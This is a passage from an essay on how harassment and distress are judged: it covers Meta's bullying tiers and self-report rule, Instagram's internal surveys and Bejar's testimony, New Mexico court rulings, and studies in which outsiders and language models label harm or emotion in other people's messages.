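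Feinberg also considered people who are outraged merely to know that something is happening out of sight. Brubaker quotes the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's objection that if such outrage could justify prohibition, people would be free only to do "things to which no one seriously objects". Feinberg made an exception for people with a personal connection, such as a widow who learns that researchers smashed her husband's face in an experiment. Someone who hears that colleagues sang about their divorce behind their back is more like the widow than like a stranger who disapproves of rude songs.

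### Concept creep

In a 2016 paper, the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychologists' concepts of harm, such as abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice, had expanded to cover new kinds of behaviour and milder cases of the old kinds, which he called "concept creep". For instance, researchers who once used "bullying" mainly for repeated aggression among schoolchildren now apply it to adults at work. Haslam thought concept creep was often well motivated but could lead people to treat ordinary troubles as illnesses and to see themselves as helpless victims. McBain (2022), in *How “trauma” became a front in the culture war*, reports that Haslam had not expected the paper to draw him into political arguments.

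If he is right, a standard based on what people call harmful will become stricter over time without anyone deciding to change it. A complainant who says "traumatised" today may also mean something milder than one who used the word forty years ago, much as Justice Downs warned in *Police v B*.

One reply is that a broader concept may correct an earlier failure to notice harm. In the mid-1970s Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because a professor kept touching her. She had no accepted name for what he had done, so she gave "personal" reasons for leaving, and the state refused her unemployment benefits. Activists who took up her case chose the phrase "sexual harassment". The *Ellison* majority welcomed this sort of change and expected the legal standard to change along with the views of reasonable women.

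Haslam's critics can also point out that a change in how people use a word does not show whether a particular person is suffering. Concept creep may be a reason to doubt that "trauma" is the right word for a colleague's distress, but not that the colleague cannot sleep. People who draft rules for cases they will never see can reduce the problem of shifting meanings by naming effects, such as lost sleep or being unable to work, instead of relying on words like "abusive" and "harmful".

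### Wrongs without distress

Feinberg described a group of women miners who were horrified to discover peepholes bored through the wall of their shower room. Men had presumably been watching them before that, and it is hard to believe that the men did nothing wrong until the women noticed the holes.

DT Next's *Moral Harm* argues that fake sexual images do not strictly violate privacy, because they reveal nothing true about the person's body, but that the severe distress of discovering them is enough to condemn the technology. This argument is strong when the person finds out. If she never does, it provides only a reason to avoid the risk of discovery, and a man who makes an image for himself and deletes it the same day could say that he had avoided that risk.

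A better explanation is that he used her likeness in a way that only she had the right to permit. If distress is only evidence of a wrong, the image and her lack of consent are evidence too, and he wronged her even if she never finds out. According to the legal journal Jotwell, some courts sometimes award one sum for the violation of a right and another for the distress. A chatbot can therefore refuse to make such an image without predicting how she would feel, and the user's promise that she will never see it doesn't remove the reason to refuse.

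A subjective-distress standard can also miss harm to people who have come to accept abuse. Someone whose partner insults them every day may sincerely say that it doesn't bother them. The economist Amartya Sen cited a 1944 health survey near Calcutta in which 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. He thought that people with very little often learn to expect little and stop complaining, so he did not conclude that the widows were healthier.

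These cases are a problem for anyone who treats the affected person's judgement as final. An objective standard based on an ordinary person in the same position can also miss the harm, because most people in that position may have learned to put up with insults. Yet an outsider who overrules someone's statement that they are fine risks the dismissiveness that Fricker criticises. The outsider can avoid some of this by believing what the person says about their feelings and looking elsewhere for harm, for example at whether they control their own money or dare to disagree. The same check distinguishes an abused partner from old friends who insult each other for fun, since either friend can tell the other to stop.

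The user may offer to sing the divorce song only when the colleague is out of the room. That would spare the colleague's feelings as long as nobody told them about it. But if the song makes the colleague look pathetic, their staff may still respect them less, and the colleague may never learn why.

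## What platforms remove and what users say distressed them

A moderator who reviews a video of the divorce song hears no witnesses and has many other posts waiting. Large platforms therefore base their harassment rules on proxies, which are observable facts that a decision-maker uses in place of distress it cannot observe. Users' answers to researchers suggest that these rules miss much of what upsets people.

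### Meta's four tiers

Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* standard, which applies to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, sorts prohibited content into four tiers. The number of tiers that protect a person depends mainly on their age and fame.

Tier 1 protects everyone, including heads of government. Under it, Meta removes calls for a particular person to commit suicide, attacks on someone for having experienced sexual assault or domestic abuse, severe sexualised comments, and threats to publish a private address. A few Tier 1 protections, such as the one against mocking a medical condition, cover an adult public figure only if the poster "purposefully exposed" them to the attack, for instance by tagging them.

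Tier 2 adds protection for all minors, private adults and "limited scope" public figures, such as activists, journalists and people who became famous involuntarily. It covers harassing pranks, claims about their sexual activity, and comparisons to insects or filth.

Tier 3 protects private individuals and minors who became famous involuntarily. It covers targeted swearing, claims about romantic involvement, negative claims about character or ability, and expressions of contempt. Private adults get this protection only if they report the post themselves. Tier 4 protects only private minors, and includes allegations of criminal behaviour.

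Meta gives minors more protection because it thinks bullying can affect them more, so age is a proxy for how severe the distress is likely to be. Tagging someone in an attack makes them more likely to see it. Meta protects public figures less because it wants to allow critical discussion of them. Their fame isn't a proxy for distress, since a cruel song may hurt a minister as much as anyone else.

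The table applies the standard to possible verses of the divorce song, assuming a guest posts the video and the colleague is a private adult.

| What the verse says about the colleague | Likely category | Must the colleague report it? |
|---|---|---|
| They deserved their former spouse's violence | Tier 1, attack based on domestic abuse | No |
| They slept with half the sales team | Tier 2, claim about sexual activity | No |
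| They are already dating someone in accounts | Tier 3, claim about romantic involvement | Yes |
| They were a useless parent | Tier 3, negative claim about character or ability | Yes |
| They look like a certain cartoon character | Tier 3, comparison based on appearance | Yes |
| They spent their birthday alone in a hotel | Probably none | A report would probably not help |

The verse about the birthday could easily be the one that distresses the colleague most, but it states a fact and fits none of the categories. Meta could remove the line about the sales team without asking whether it upset the colleague, who might have laughed at it.

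The colleague could also lose some protection if the video spreads and newspapers cover it, because they may then become a limited scope public figure. Adults in that position keep Tier 2 protection but lose Tier 3, so Meta would no longer remove the verses about dating and parenting even if the colleague reported them. This would happen as the audience grew, when the song would probably be hurting them most.

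Other large platforms combine similar proxies differently. As of 2025, YouTube's harassment policy focused on content and prohibited prolonged insults about traits such as a person's body or protected characteristics. A song that mocked only the divorce would probably have been allowed. Under X's abuse policy, the company sometimes needed to hear directly from the target before it acted, which is closer to Meta's Tier 3.

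### When only the affected person's report counts

Under a self-report requirement, a platform removes content only if the affected person, or someone they have authorised, reports it. Meta says it uses the requirement because a report helps it understand that the person "feels bullied or harassed". Without such reports, moderators would delete a lot of friendly teasing.

The requirement is the closest Meta's standard comes to a subjective element, but the affected person only has to confirm that the content is unwanted. They do not have to describe lost sleep or show that their distress is serious. The content category serves as a severity threshold, since Meta has already decided which kinds of remark are bad enough to remove on request.

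For some Tier 3 items, the category barely limits what can be removed. Once a private person has reported the post, Meta will remove "neutral or positive physical descriptions" and claims about character that aren't negative, so someone could have a compliment taken down. This is almost a consent-based rule, similar to the laws that make platforms remove intimate images on request. It is easier to accept for a remark about a private person's body than it would be for an opinion about their work.

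The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, considered the requirement in *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025). In one of the two cases, a woman at an American university filmed herself confronting a transgender woman in a women's bathroom. The caption on Facebook called the transgender woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl". The post had about 43,000 views, and nine users reported it, but the transgender woman was not one of them.

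Meta told the Board that Tier 3's rule on claims about gender identity covers misgendering, and that it would have found a violation if she had reported the post herself. The Board's members all agreed that they could not apply Tier 3 without her report. Her report might have made no difference, because Meta also said it would have kept the post up as newsworthy. Meta added that it does not remove a video merely because it shows an identifiable person in a private setting without their consent.

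The other case concerned an Instagram video of a transgender girl winning a state-level race, with a caption that named her and called her a boy. Because she was a minor, she did not need to report it. A majority of the Board still held that Tier 3 did not protect her. They considered her a voluntary public figure because she had chosen to compete in a prominent championship after earlier media coverage. A minority objected that running in a race is not the same as seeking celebrity. The members disagreed about her status, and her feelings about the post would not have changed the outcome under the rule.

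The Board upheld Meta's decisions in both cases but worried about the burden that self-reporting places on the targets of abuse. It recommended that Meta let users designate trusted accounts to report on their behalf. When several people report the same post, Meta's systems merge the reports and use one to represent them all. If that one comes from a stranger, the moderator may not learn that the affected person also complained, so the Board recommended that Meta pick the report most likely to have come from the target.

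Meta answered in June 2025 that it was assessing the feasibility of both changes. According to Meta's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), which the company has updated since the decision, staff already review a post several times if people report it at different times, which reduces the risk of missing a self-report. Meta also said that reporting for someone else was technically difficult at its scale. Its published standard already accepts reports from an "authorized representative", so the dispute is partly about whether ordinary users can use that option in practice. Even schools in Meta's American partnership programme, whose reports get priority, cannot report a Tier 3 post for a pupil where the rule requires a self-report.

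### Missing and false reports

A self-report requirement works only if distressed people report. Even a colleague who knows about the video may not want to explain the divorce to a stranger, or may fear that a complaint will make things worse at work. The woman in the bathroom may have had her own reason for not reporting the post, or may never have seen it.

Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director who ran Facebook's user-protection group until 2015, returned to Instagram as a consultant from 2019 to 2021. *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, a collection he annotated, includes his October 2021 email to Mark Zuckerberg. He wrote that 51% of Instagram users said they had had a bad or harmful experience in the previous week. About 1% of them reported it, and 2% of those who did got the content taken down. That comes to about one removal for every 5,000 people with a bad experience.

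The share of people who report abuse is probably higher than 1%, because the survey behind that figure also counted complaints about too many advertisements and app crashes, which people wouldn't report as harassment. But in the same survey, the most common response to a bad experience was to block or mute the account. Users who do that may be as distressed as those who file a report, and blocking or muting gives moderators no reason to review the post.

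The number of people who report also depends on the form. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Bejar, 2023), a statement to a US Senate subcommittee, describes how he rebuilt Facebook's reporting process for teenagers before 2015. His team asked them what had happened, what they felt and how strongly, using wording it had tested with teenagers. Among users aged 13 and 14 who began the process, the share who completed it rose from 11% to 82%, although the new version had more steps. A platform that used completed reports to measure distress would have recorded a large rise, even though only the questions and the help offered had changed.

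An organised group can try to get a lawful post removed by falsely reporting it hundreds of times. A self-report requirement is a fairly good defence, because only the person targeted is entitled to complain. Meta argues against relaxing it, saying that reporting on behalf of others "may be subject to abuse" and that staff would struggle to check who was really a friend of the target. Its response to the Board's recommendation gave no figures on how often such abuse happens, so the size of the risk is hard to judge. The Board's proposal addresses much of the objection, since the affected person would choose the trusted accounts in advance.

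The requirement does not stop the affected person from complaining in bad faith. A landlord who dislikes a tenant's criticism could report it as a negative claim about character and say, truthfully, that it is unwanted. A moderator who saw only the complaint could not tell the landlord's case from the colleague's. Meta's exceptions for business reviews and criminal allegations against adults protect some such criticism, and the exclusion of public figures from Tier 3 protects more.

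### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

Between 27 June and 8 July 2021, Instagram's researchers surveyed a random sample of users about 22 kinds of problem for a project called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. According to slides filed in court three years later (Instagram, 2024), the company's existing survey covered only experiences related to its rules, and the new one drew its topics from everything users complained about.

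Each person answered questions about five of the 22 problems, chosen at random. The question about being bullied was whether anyone on Instagram had insulted or disrespected them, contacted them inappropriately, damaged their reputation, threatened them or left them out. Respondents could answer "Yes, during the last 7 days", "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "No". The designers of the older survey had introduced the middle option because people asked only about the past week tend to include earlier events. Respondents who reported recent problems then answered follow-up questions about one of them, including which emotions they had felt and for how long.

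In the previous week, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the five problems they were asked about. That share would have been higher if everyone had answered all 22 questions. It was highest among 16- and 17-year-olds, at 57.3%, and lowest among people over 45, at 31.2%. Among those aged 13 to 15, 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls said they had been bullied that week, while 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys said they had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts.

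Most of the problems came from strangers, who accounted for 93.8% of unwanted sexual advances. Bullying was more personal, and 14.6% of targets knew the bully offline. The party video would be one of those cases. Moderators are least likely to understand posts like these, because the two people share a history that the post doesn't show.

The survey is better evidence of conduct than of distress. Someone who was insulted but not hurt should still have answered yes to "Has anyone insulted you?" Other questions did mention a reaction, such as whether violent images had "bothered" the respondent, but being bothered is much milder than the serious distress that New Zealand's courts require. The follow-up questions about emotions and how long they lasted are closer to what those courts consider, but the headline rates do not depend on the answers.

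The sample has weaknesses too. People with a recent bad experience may have been keener to answer, and only 67.5% of respondents reached the final question, which asked their age. The first breakdown by age also contained an error. Bejar's email to Zuckerberg said that 24.4% of those aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. According to his later notes, that was the share among teenagers who had reported some bad experience. The corrected figure for all teenagers in that age group was 13%.

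Particle News' *Meta Presses Key Witness Over Teen Harm Research* reports a sample of nearly 238,000 people, all aged 13 to 15. The age range cannot be right, since the slides include results for adults. With a sample near that size, chance would have little effect on the results, and the larger doubts are about who answered and how they understood the questions. Meta's lawyers challenged the survey's credibility when they cross-examined Bejar in New Mexico.

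### Upsetting posts that broke no rule

Bejar also testified about findings from his work at Facebook before 2015, which predate the Instagram survey and bear more directly on the difference between distress and rule-breaking. His team knew that "well over 90%" of the issues people reported did not technically break the company's rules. The content looked benign to staff in half of the cases that teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences. And 90% of people whose posts other users reported said they had not meant to upset anyone.

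The finding about teenagers is the most useful of these because it excludes mild annoyances. A photograph of five friends at a beach might look harmless to anyone except a sixth friend who was not invited. A reviewer with a list of prohibited words would leave it up, and so would a careful reviewer with plenty of time, unless someone explained that a friend had been left out.

The teenagers' distress does not show that Facebook should have removed those photographs. Some teenagers may have been unusually sensitive, and the five friends had every right to post their picture. Bejar found that the content mattered less than supporting the teenager at the time. He did not argue for removal, and he told Zuckerberg that he did not think more rules or more content review were the solution.

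He gave the example of his 16-year-old daughter, who posted a video about cars and got the comment "Get back to the kitchen". She was deeply upset, but he considered the comment far from breaking any rule. He wanted the platform to ask her what had happened, tell the commenter privately how the remark had been received, and punish only people who carried on. He argued that someone who experiences harassment is "the source of truth for that". A company can accept this more readily when it leads to a private message to the commenter than when it leads to a deleted post or a closed account.

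The claim that 90% of posters meant no harm is the weakest of the three. The posters were answering a company that could punish them, so they had a reason to deny meaning harm. Some were surely honest, since teasers in the roommate study by Kruger and colleagues rated their teasing as kinder than its targets did. The figure may also include many people who had posted something unremarkable and didn't know anyone minded.

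The testimony doesn't include the sample sizes or explain how staff decided that something was benign, and the results describe Facebook as it was more than a decade ago. Later research inside the company is consistent with them. Bejar's notes describe a Facebook presentation, based on 2018 data, showing that users rated borderline posts, which came close to breaking a rule, just as harmful as posts that broke one.

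### Why prevalence figures are so much lower

Meta's main public measure of harmful content is prevalence, the estimated share of all views that go to rule-breaking posts. In late 2021 the company put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Instagram at roughly 5 views in every 10,000. That figure and a survey in which about one young teenager in ten had been bullied in a week could both be accurate, because prevalence is a share of views, not of people.

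Part of the gap arises because prevalence is a share of views, while the survey result is a share of people. If 5 in every 10,000 views are of bullying, spread evenly, then someone who sees 2,000 posts in a week has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^2000, or about 63%, of seeing at least one bullying post. A tiny share of views can therefore affect a large share of people, although in reality bullying is not spread evenly, and seeing it is different from being its target.

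Counting views also gives the most weight to content with the largest audience. A mildly offensive joke that a million people scroll past counts a million times as much as a cruel comment that only its target sees, once. A single viewing of the party video counts as one view even if it leaves the colleague unable to sleep for a month.

The rest of the gap comes from the rules. The comment about the kitchen doesn't count toward the prevalence of bullying if it breaks no rule. A Tier 3 insult aimed at a private adult doesn't count unless that person reports it, so the published figure is lower when people suffer without reporting. Meanwhile, the survey's broadest figure overstates harm because it includes the advertisements and the crashes.

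Meta's researchers understood that the measures differed. According to an internal page about the older survey, the company sometimes defined problems differently from its users, and the survey was a way to learn about perceptions that prevalence would not capture. When prevalence falls, people are probably seeing fewer posts of the kinds Meta prohibits, but this is poor evidence that they are less distressed, since they may be upset mostly by posts that Meta allows.

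Neither measure connects a particular post to a particular person's reaction. Reviewers who estimate prevalence don't ask the people in the posts about them, and the survey didn't examine the posts that respondents had in mind. Bejar told Zuckerberg in 2021 that the company did not know what share of the content people experienced as harassment broke its rules. To find out, researchers would need both the messages and the recipients' judgements of them. Some have since obtained these by asking young people to donate their Instagram conversations.

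### A survey after Meta relaxed its rules

In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and said it would rely less on automated detection for less severe violations. Three advocacy groups, UltraViolet, All Out and GLAAD, then surveyed about 7,000 users of its platforms. 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened ‘Hateful Conduct’ Policy* reports that more than 90% were concerned about an increase in harmful content and felt less protected from it. Two-thirds had witnessed such content, and one in six said they had been the target of gender-based or sexual violence on a Meta platform.

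These percentages cannot be generalized to all of Meta's users. The advocacy groups surveyed people in categories that Meta's policy lists as protected, such as race, disability or sexual orientation, and the respondents' average age was 50. Instagram's own survey had found the fewest problems among people over 45, so an older sample might be expected to report less harm. But people who answer an advocacy group's questions about a policy change probably already have a view of it.

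The groups also had no matching survey from before January 2025. They asked people whether they felt less safe than they used to, and the answers depend on memory and on what respondents had read about the change. Those answers are reasonable evidence that many people in these groups were worried, but much weaker evidence that attacks on them had become more common.

This survey's definition of harm also differs from Instagram's. The groups defined harmful content as direct attacks on people because of a protected characteristic, which closely follows the wording of Meta's policy. Respondents were therefore partly judging whether a post met a definition, as a moderator would. A colleague humiliated by the divorce song would have had nothing to report under that definition.

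### User surveys and prevalence in court

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about safety, and set the penalty at $375 million for 75,000 violations of the state's consumer-protection law. Lee reports in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* that the jurors considered specific statements by Zuckerberg and other executives, and a list of things the company had allegedly failed to disclose, such as how common content about teenage suicide was.

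Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the state's separate claim that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued in August, he found that Meta's published prevalence reports did not adequately disclose the risks to young users. The reports were hard to find. He also cited an expert, Nathaniel Lubin, who said they assessed Meta's "own compliance with its own ability to detect problems" rather than how common the problems were.

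Lubin's criticism is stronger as a criticism of the rules than of detection. Meta estimates prevalence by having reviewers label a sample of views, so the figure can include posts that its automated systems missed, but it leaves out posts that hurt people without breaking a rule.

The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment, and to give users a simple, visible way to report unwanted sexual advances. Bejar had complained in 2023 that teenagers had no such option. If New Mexico's teenagers use the new tool, the number of reports there will rise, and people comparing it with earlier years could easily conclude that behaviour had worsened when teenagers were only reporting more of it.

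The judgment does not name the Instagram survey. Judge Biedscheid relied mainly on health data, expert witnesses and people who worked with children in New Mexico, so his ruling supports the criticism of prevalence reports without endorsing the survey's rates. He was also deciding whether the platforms harmed young people as a group, which a court can find from statistics, whereas a judge in a case like *Police v B* needs evidence about one woman.

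The gap between the two measures came up again that month in a federal trial brought by a group of states. Bejar testified that the prevalence figures Meta had published were much lower than the rates of harm in its internal data (MLex, 2026). Meta said that it strongly disagreed with the states' allegations, and that it had listened to parents and done in-depth research to understand the issues that mattered most. On 26 August it agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The California Attorney General says the terms include an independent auditor and a ban on misleading statements about safety features. The settlement ended the trial before a verdict, so there was no ruling in that case on whether Meta had deceived its users by publishing the low figures while it held the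 high ones.

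## Experiments comparing people's own labels with outsiders' labels

Some researchers have asked people to label messages from their own lives, then asked strangers to label the same messages. The people involved supply insider labels and the strangers supply outsider labels. Unlike user surveys, these experiments connect particular messages with particular reactions. Developers build most harm graders on outsider labels, so they need to know how far these differ from insider labels, and in which direction.

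### Measuring agreement

Suppose the staff of an office hear 100 jokes about themselves in a year and privately mark 10 of them as hurtful. An outsider reads all 100 and flags 20.

| | Staff marked it hurtful | Staff did not |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider flagged it | 8 | 12 |
| Outsider did not flag it | 2 | 78 |

- Precision is the share of the outsider's flags that were right: 8/20, or 0.40.
- Recall is the share of the hurtful jokes that the outsider found: 8/10, or 0.80.
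- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.53. It is low if either of them is low.
- Cohen's kappa is agreement beyond chance. The outsider and the staff agreed on 86 jokes. If the outsider had handed out 20 flags at random, they would still have agreed on about 74. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74), or 0.46. Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0.

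Kappa is useful because raw agreement is misleading when hurtful messages are rare. An outsider who flagged nothing would agree with the staff on 90 jokes out of 100 but score a kappa of zero. In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025), pairs of annotators gave the same label to 97.2% of the Instagram messages they both read. But only 41 of the 7,528 messages in the final dataset counted as harassment, so two people who answered "no" every time would have agreed even more often. Both annotators were also outsiders, so their agreement doesn't measure how many recipients felt harassed.

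### Instagram messages that young people flagged

Park, Gracie and colleagues (2024), in *Personally Targeted Risk vs. Humor*, asked 100 young people in the United States, aged 13 to 21, to donate their private Instagram conversations. The participants marked each conversation that had made them or someone else feel uncomfortable or unsafe, then picked out the messages responsible. Two of six undergraduate research assistants also read each conversation and applied the same definition. The analysis covered pictures, videos and other media.

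The young people flagged 41 items and the assistants flagged 645. The two groups had only 12 flagged items in common, so they flagged 674 different items in total. If the young people's flags count as correct, the assistants' precision was about 2% (12/645), their recall was about 29% (12/41), and their F1 was about 0.035. Calculating kappa would also require the number of items that neither group flagged, which Park and colleagues do not report.

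The young people flagged 41 items. The assistants flagged nearly 16 times as many but missed 29 of those 41, which shows that the two groups were looking for different things.

| Share of each group's flags | Young people | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 38% | 13% |
| Sexual messages | 16% | 47% |
| Aimed personally at the participant | 88% | 13% |
| Humorous | 10% | 57% |
| Sent by a friend | 3% | 90% |
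| Sent by an acquaintance or stranger | 95% | 7% |

The figures for senders are the least secure, because Park and colleagues knew the relationship for only 255 of the assistants' items.

Most of what only the assistants flagged was material that friends had swapped for fun, such as sexual jokes and memes. The young people rarely objected to these, but some did object to a similar joke from a stranger. The young people also flagged messages that looked innocuous. One sender posted thirteen selfies and kept asking a participant to rate them. The participant asked the sender to stop and labelled the messages as harassment, but the assistants flagged none of them, even though they could read the whole conversation, including the request to stop. They seem to have judged the pictures and overlooked the repeated requests for ratings.

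Park and colleagues suggest that the assistants over-flagged because of the "third-person effect", a tendency to believe that media influence other people more than oneself. The assistants may have wanted to protect teenagers from jokes that they would not have minded themselves. This is a guess, because nobody asked the assistants for their reasons. The definition may also have contributed, since almost any crude joke might make "someone else" uncomfortable.

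The assistants were probably wrong less often than the 2% figure suggests. Participants who marked a conversation as safe did not go through its individual messages, and people sorting a large archive for a $50 gift card may skip things or forget how they felt. The 29 missed items are stronger evidence of error, because a participant chose to flag each one. But all 41 flags came from 18 people, and if each selfie was counted separately, one persistent sender accounts for almost a third of the flags.

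Some participants had sent their friends screenshots of themselves harassing somebody else. The assistants flagged these screenshots and the participants did not. The participants were insiders to the conversation with their friends, but the person they had harassed was outside it. Similarly, when a user asks a chatbot for the divorce song and considers it harmless, that label comes from an insider who is not the person affected.

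### Posts about being bullied

TalkLife is a peer-support app where users, most of them aged 15 to 24, write about their troubles and file each post under one of more than thirty categories. Kim, Razi and colleagues (2021), in *You Don't Know How I Feel*, treated the user's choice of category as the insider label. They sampled 2,000 posts, 1,200 that users had filed under Bullying and 200 each under Mental Health, Family, Friends and Relationships. Five undergraduates then sorted the posts into the same five categories.

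After discussion, the undergraduates labeled 535 posts as bullying, while the posts' authors had labeled 1,200, so the undergraduates found at most 45% of the posts that the authors considered to be about bullying. The undergraduates had first disagreed about 352 posts, which they settled in a two-hour discussion. This raised their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, from 0.47 to 0.79. No authors took part in the discussion, so there was little reason for it to bring the undergraduates' labels closer to the authors' labels.

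Kim and colleagues then trained simple text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new posts, half of them from the Bullying category. They treated the author's category as the right answer in both cases. The table gives the results for the two versions they chose as best, averaged over two training sets.

| Classifier trained on | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
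| Authors' labels | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Outsiders' labels | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The two classifiers had similar overall accuracy, so a developer who checked only that figure would miss how much their errors differed. The outsider-trained version missed 71% of the bullying posts and wrongly flagged 9% of the other posts, while the author-trained version missed 28% and wrongly flagged about 47%. Because accuracy was so similar, much of the difference may lie in how readily each version flagged a post, and less in how well it could tell bullying posts from others. A neural network also missed more bullying posts when trained on outsiders' labels, and its recall was lower than the earlier classifiers' with both sets of labels, at 0.36 for authors' and 0.17 for outsiders'.

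Both precision figures would be much lower on a real platform, where far fewer than half of posts concern bullying. If one post in 100 did, and the error rates stayed the same, about 1.5% of the author-trained version's flags would be correct, compared with about 3% of the other's. Kim and colleagues argue that false alarms matter little when a flag leads to an offer of help, but matter more when a platform removes people for breaking its rules. They would use insider labels for offering help and outsider labels for enforcing rules.

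The outsiders' low recall came partly from their instructions. They agreed to label a post as bullying only if it clearly described harassment, and to answer "no" when they were unsure or when the author was sad but didn't give harassment as the cause. A classifier trained on their labels relied more on angry words, while one trained on the posters' own labels gave more weight to words about death, which turn up when people describe what bullying has done to them. The outsider-trained classifier missed a post that began "I'm so tired of being picked on by others" and went on to describe self-harm and wanting to die.

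The undergraduates were reading victims' own accounts of bullying, not the messages the bullies sent. These accounts should have been much easier to assess than the original insults, but the undergraduates still missed many cases. However, Kim and colleagues had made the task harder by leaving out any post that contained the word "bully".

The category an author chooses is also an imperfect record of their suffering. The undergraduates classed a post about a boyfriend's slap as bullying, but someone who had been slapped could reasonably file the post under Relationships and be just as distressed. Another author might choose Bullying for a general comment on how people treat each other. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "bullying" covers, and may not be about whether the authors were in pain.

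### Emotions in people's own posts

Li and colleagues had 123 social media users label the emotions in their own posts, then tested whether outsiders match those labels better when they resemble the author. For each of the 729 posts, they recruited three annotators of the same age group, gender and race as the author, and three who differed in at least two of these. Everyone chose from 27 emotions plus "neutral". Five language models released in 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task.

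Each score below is a macro average, the mean of the separate scores for each emotion, so a rare emotion like grief counts as much as joy.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Annotators who were similar to the author did slightly better than those who were not. The models' advantage was entirely in recall. They identified more of the author's emotions, but their precision was no better than that of the similar annotators, and well over half of the emotions they named were ones the author had not chosen. The scoring may also have put the human annotators at a disadvantage, because Li and colleagues took a majority vote within each group, which discards any emotion that only one person in three noticed. Giving the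 models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

Outsiders' labels matched the writers' own labels well when a post used plain words like "happy" or "thank you", and badly when the text gave few clues. One writer introduced a dove in two short sentences and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Others used emotional language but called their own posts neutral. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service conversations, agreement between participants and outsiders was also low, averaging 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

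These results concern people who wrote posts, not people targeted by messages. Li and colleagues asked people which emotions their posts expressed, which may differ from what they felt while writing.

### Newer models

More recent tests give models far more context. For *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) collected the private Instagram messages of 80 American adolescents, many at raised risk of depression or suicide. Ten open-weight reasoning models, including gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-27B, searched each adolescent's messages from one month and predicted that adolescent's answers to questionnaires about the same month. To protect the messages, the researchers ran every model on their own secure computers, so they did not test the leading commercial systems.

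The table shows the average results for the best search method. A correlation of 1 would mean the predicted scores rose and fell exactly in line with the adolescents' own scores, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| What the questionnaire asked about | Answers predicted exactly | Correlation with the person's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Communication about mental health | 38% | 0.38 |
| Discrimination | 85% | 0.31 |
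| Hostility, exclusion and other bad experiences with peers | 75% | 0.27 |
| Belonging | 16% | 0.05 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 22% | −0.14 |
| Social support | 28% | −0.22 |

The top three topics are mostly events that leave evidence in the messages, such as an insult or a disclosure. The others depend more on how the adolescent viewed what happened. Even for discrimination, the models were much better at predicting typical answers than at identifying which adolescents had suffered more of it.

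The models' most informative errors concerned social support. They often found comforting messages and concluded that the recipient felt supported when the recipient had reported otherwise, possibly because friends send more comfort to someone who is struggling. A more targeted search improved most of the predictions but made the overall support scores less accurate, so overlooked messages don't fully explain the errors. A model could make the opposite mistake with teasing, concluding from insults that the recipient felt insulted.

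Results for speech are slightly more hopeful. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested models trained on observers' labels against people's ratings of their own emotions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.3 on unscripted monologues for how positive or negative the speaker felt, and close to zero for how calm or excited. When the speaker was talking about something of great personal importance, the best model, working from transcripts, reached 0.8 for how positive or negative the speaker felt. A language model had judged which passages were important, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its ratings for obvious errors. If the finding holds, a model might judge the colleague's feelings quite well from the colleague's own account of the divorce, but it does not have that account when a user asks for the song.

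For *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 66 Chinese people aged 13 to 21 and collected 5,092 remarks that the young people considered toxic and adults did not. About a third were messages the participants had received, and the rest came from public datasets. GPT-4o distinguished such remarks from harmless ones with 61% accuracy, which rose to about 68% when the researchers told it the young person's age and gender, who had sent the remark, and which features of the text tended to matter. Perspective API's accuracy was 44%. GPT-4o mostly missed short, indirect criticism, such as "Actually, everyone knows whether you've worked hard or not", and it wrongly flagged jokes and venting. These results do not show how often adults miss such remarks, because the researchers collected only remarks that adults had judged harmless.

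*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) tests two newer commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled by outsiders rather than by the commenters.

### How much outsiders think rejection hurts

Psychologists have studied a related error, in which people who are not in pain underestimate other people's pain. Kellogg Insight's *Downplaying Social Pain* (2011) describes five experiments by Loran Nordgren, Kasia Banas and Geoff MacDonald. All five used Cyberball, a computer game in which the participant tosses a ball with what seem to be two other people. The computer controls those players and can leave the participant out by passing them the ball only a tenth of the time instead of a third.

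In the first experiment, people who had just been left out rated not being invited to a party or being turned down for a date as more unpleasant, but their ratings of situations involving anger, fear or disappointment were no higher. In the second, bad news about a supposed intelligence test did not have the same effect, so the change seemed specific to rejection.

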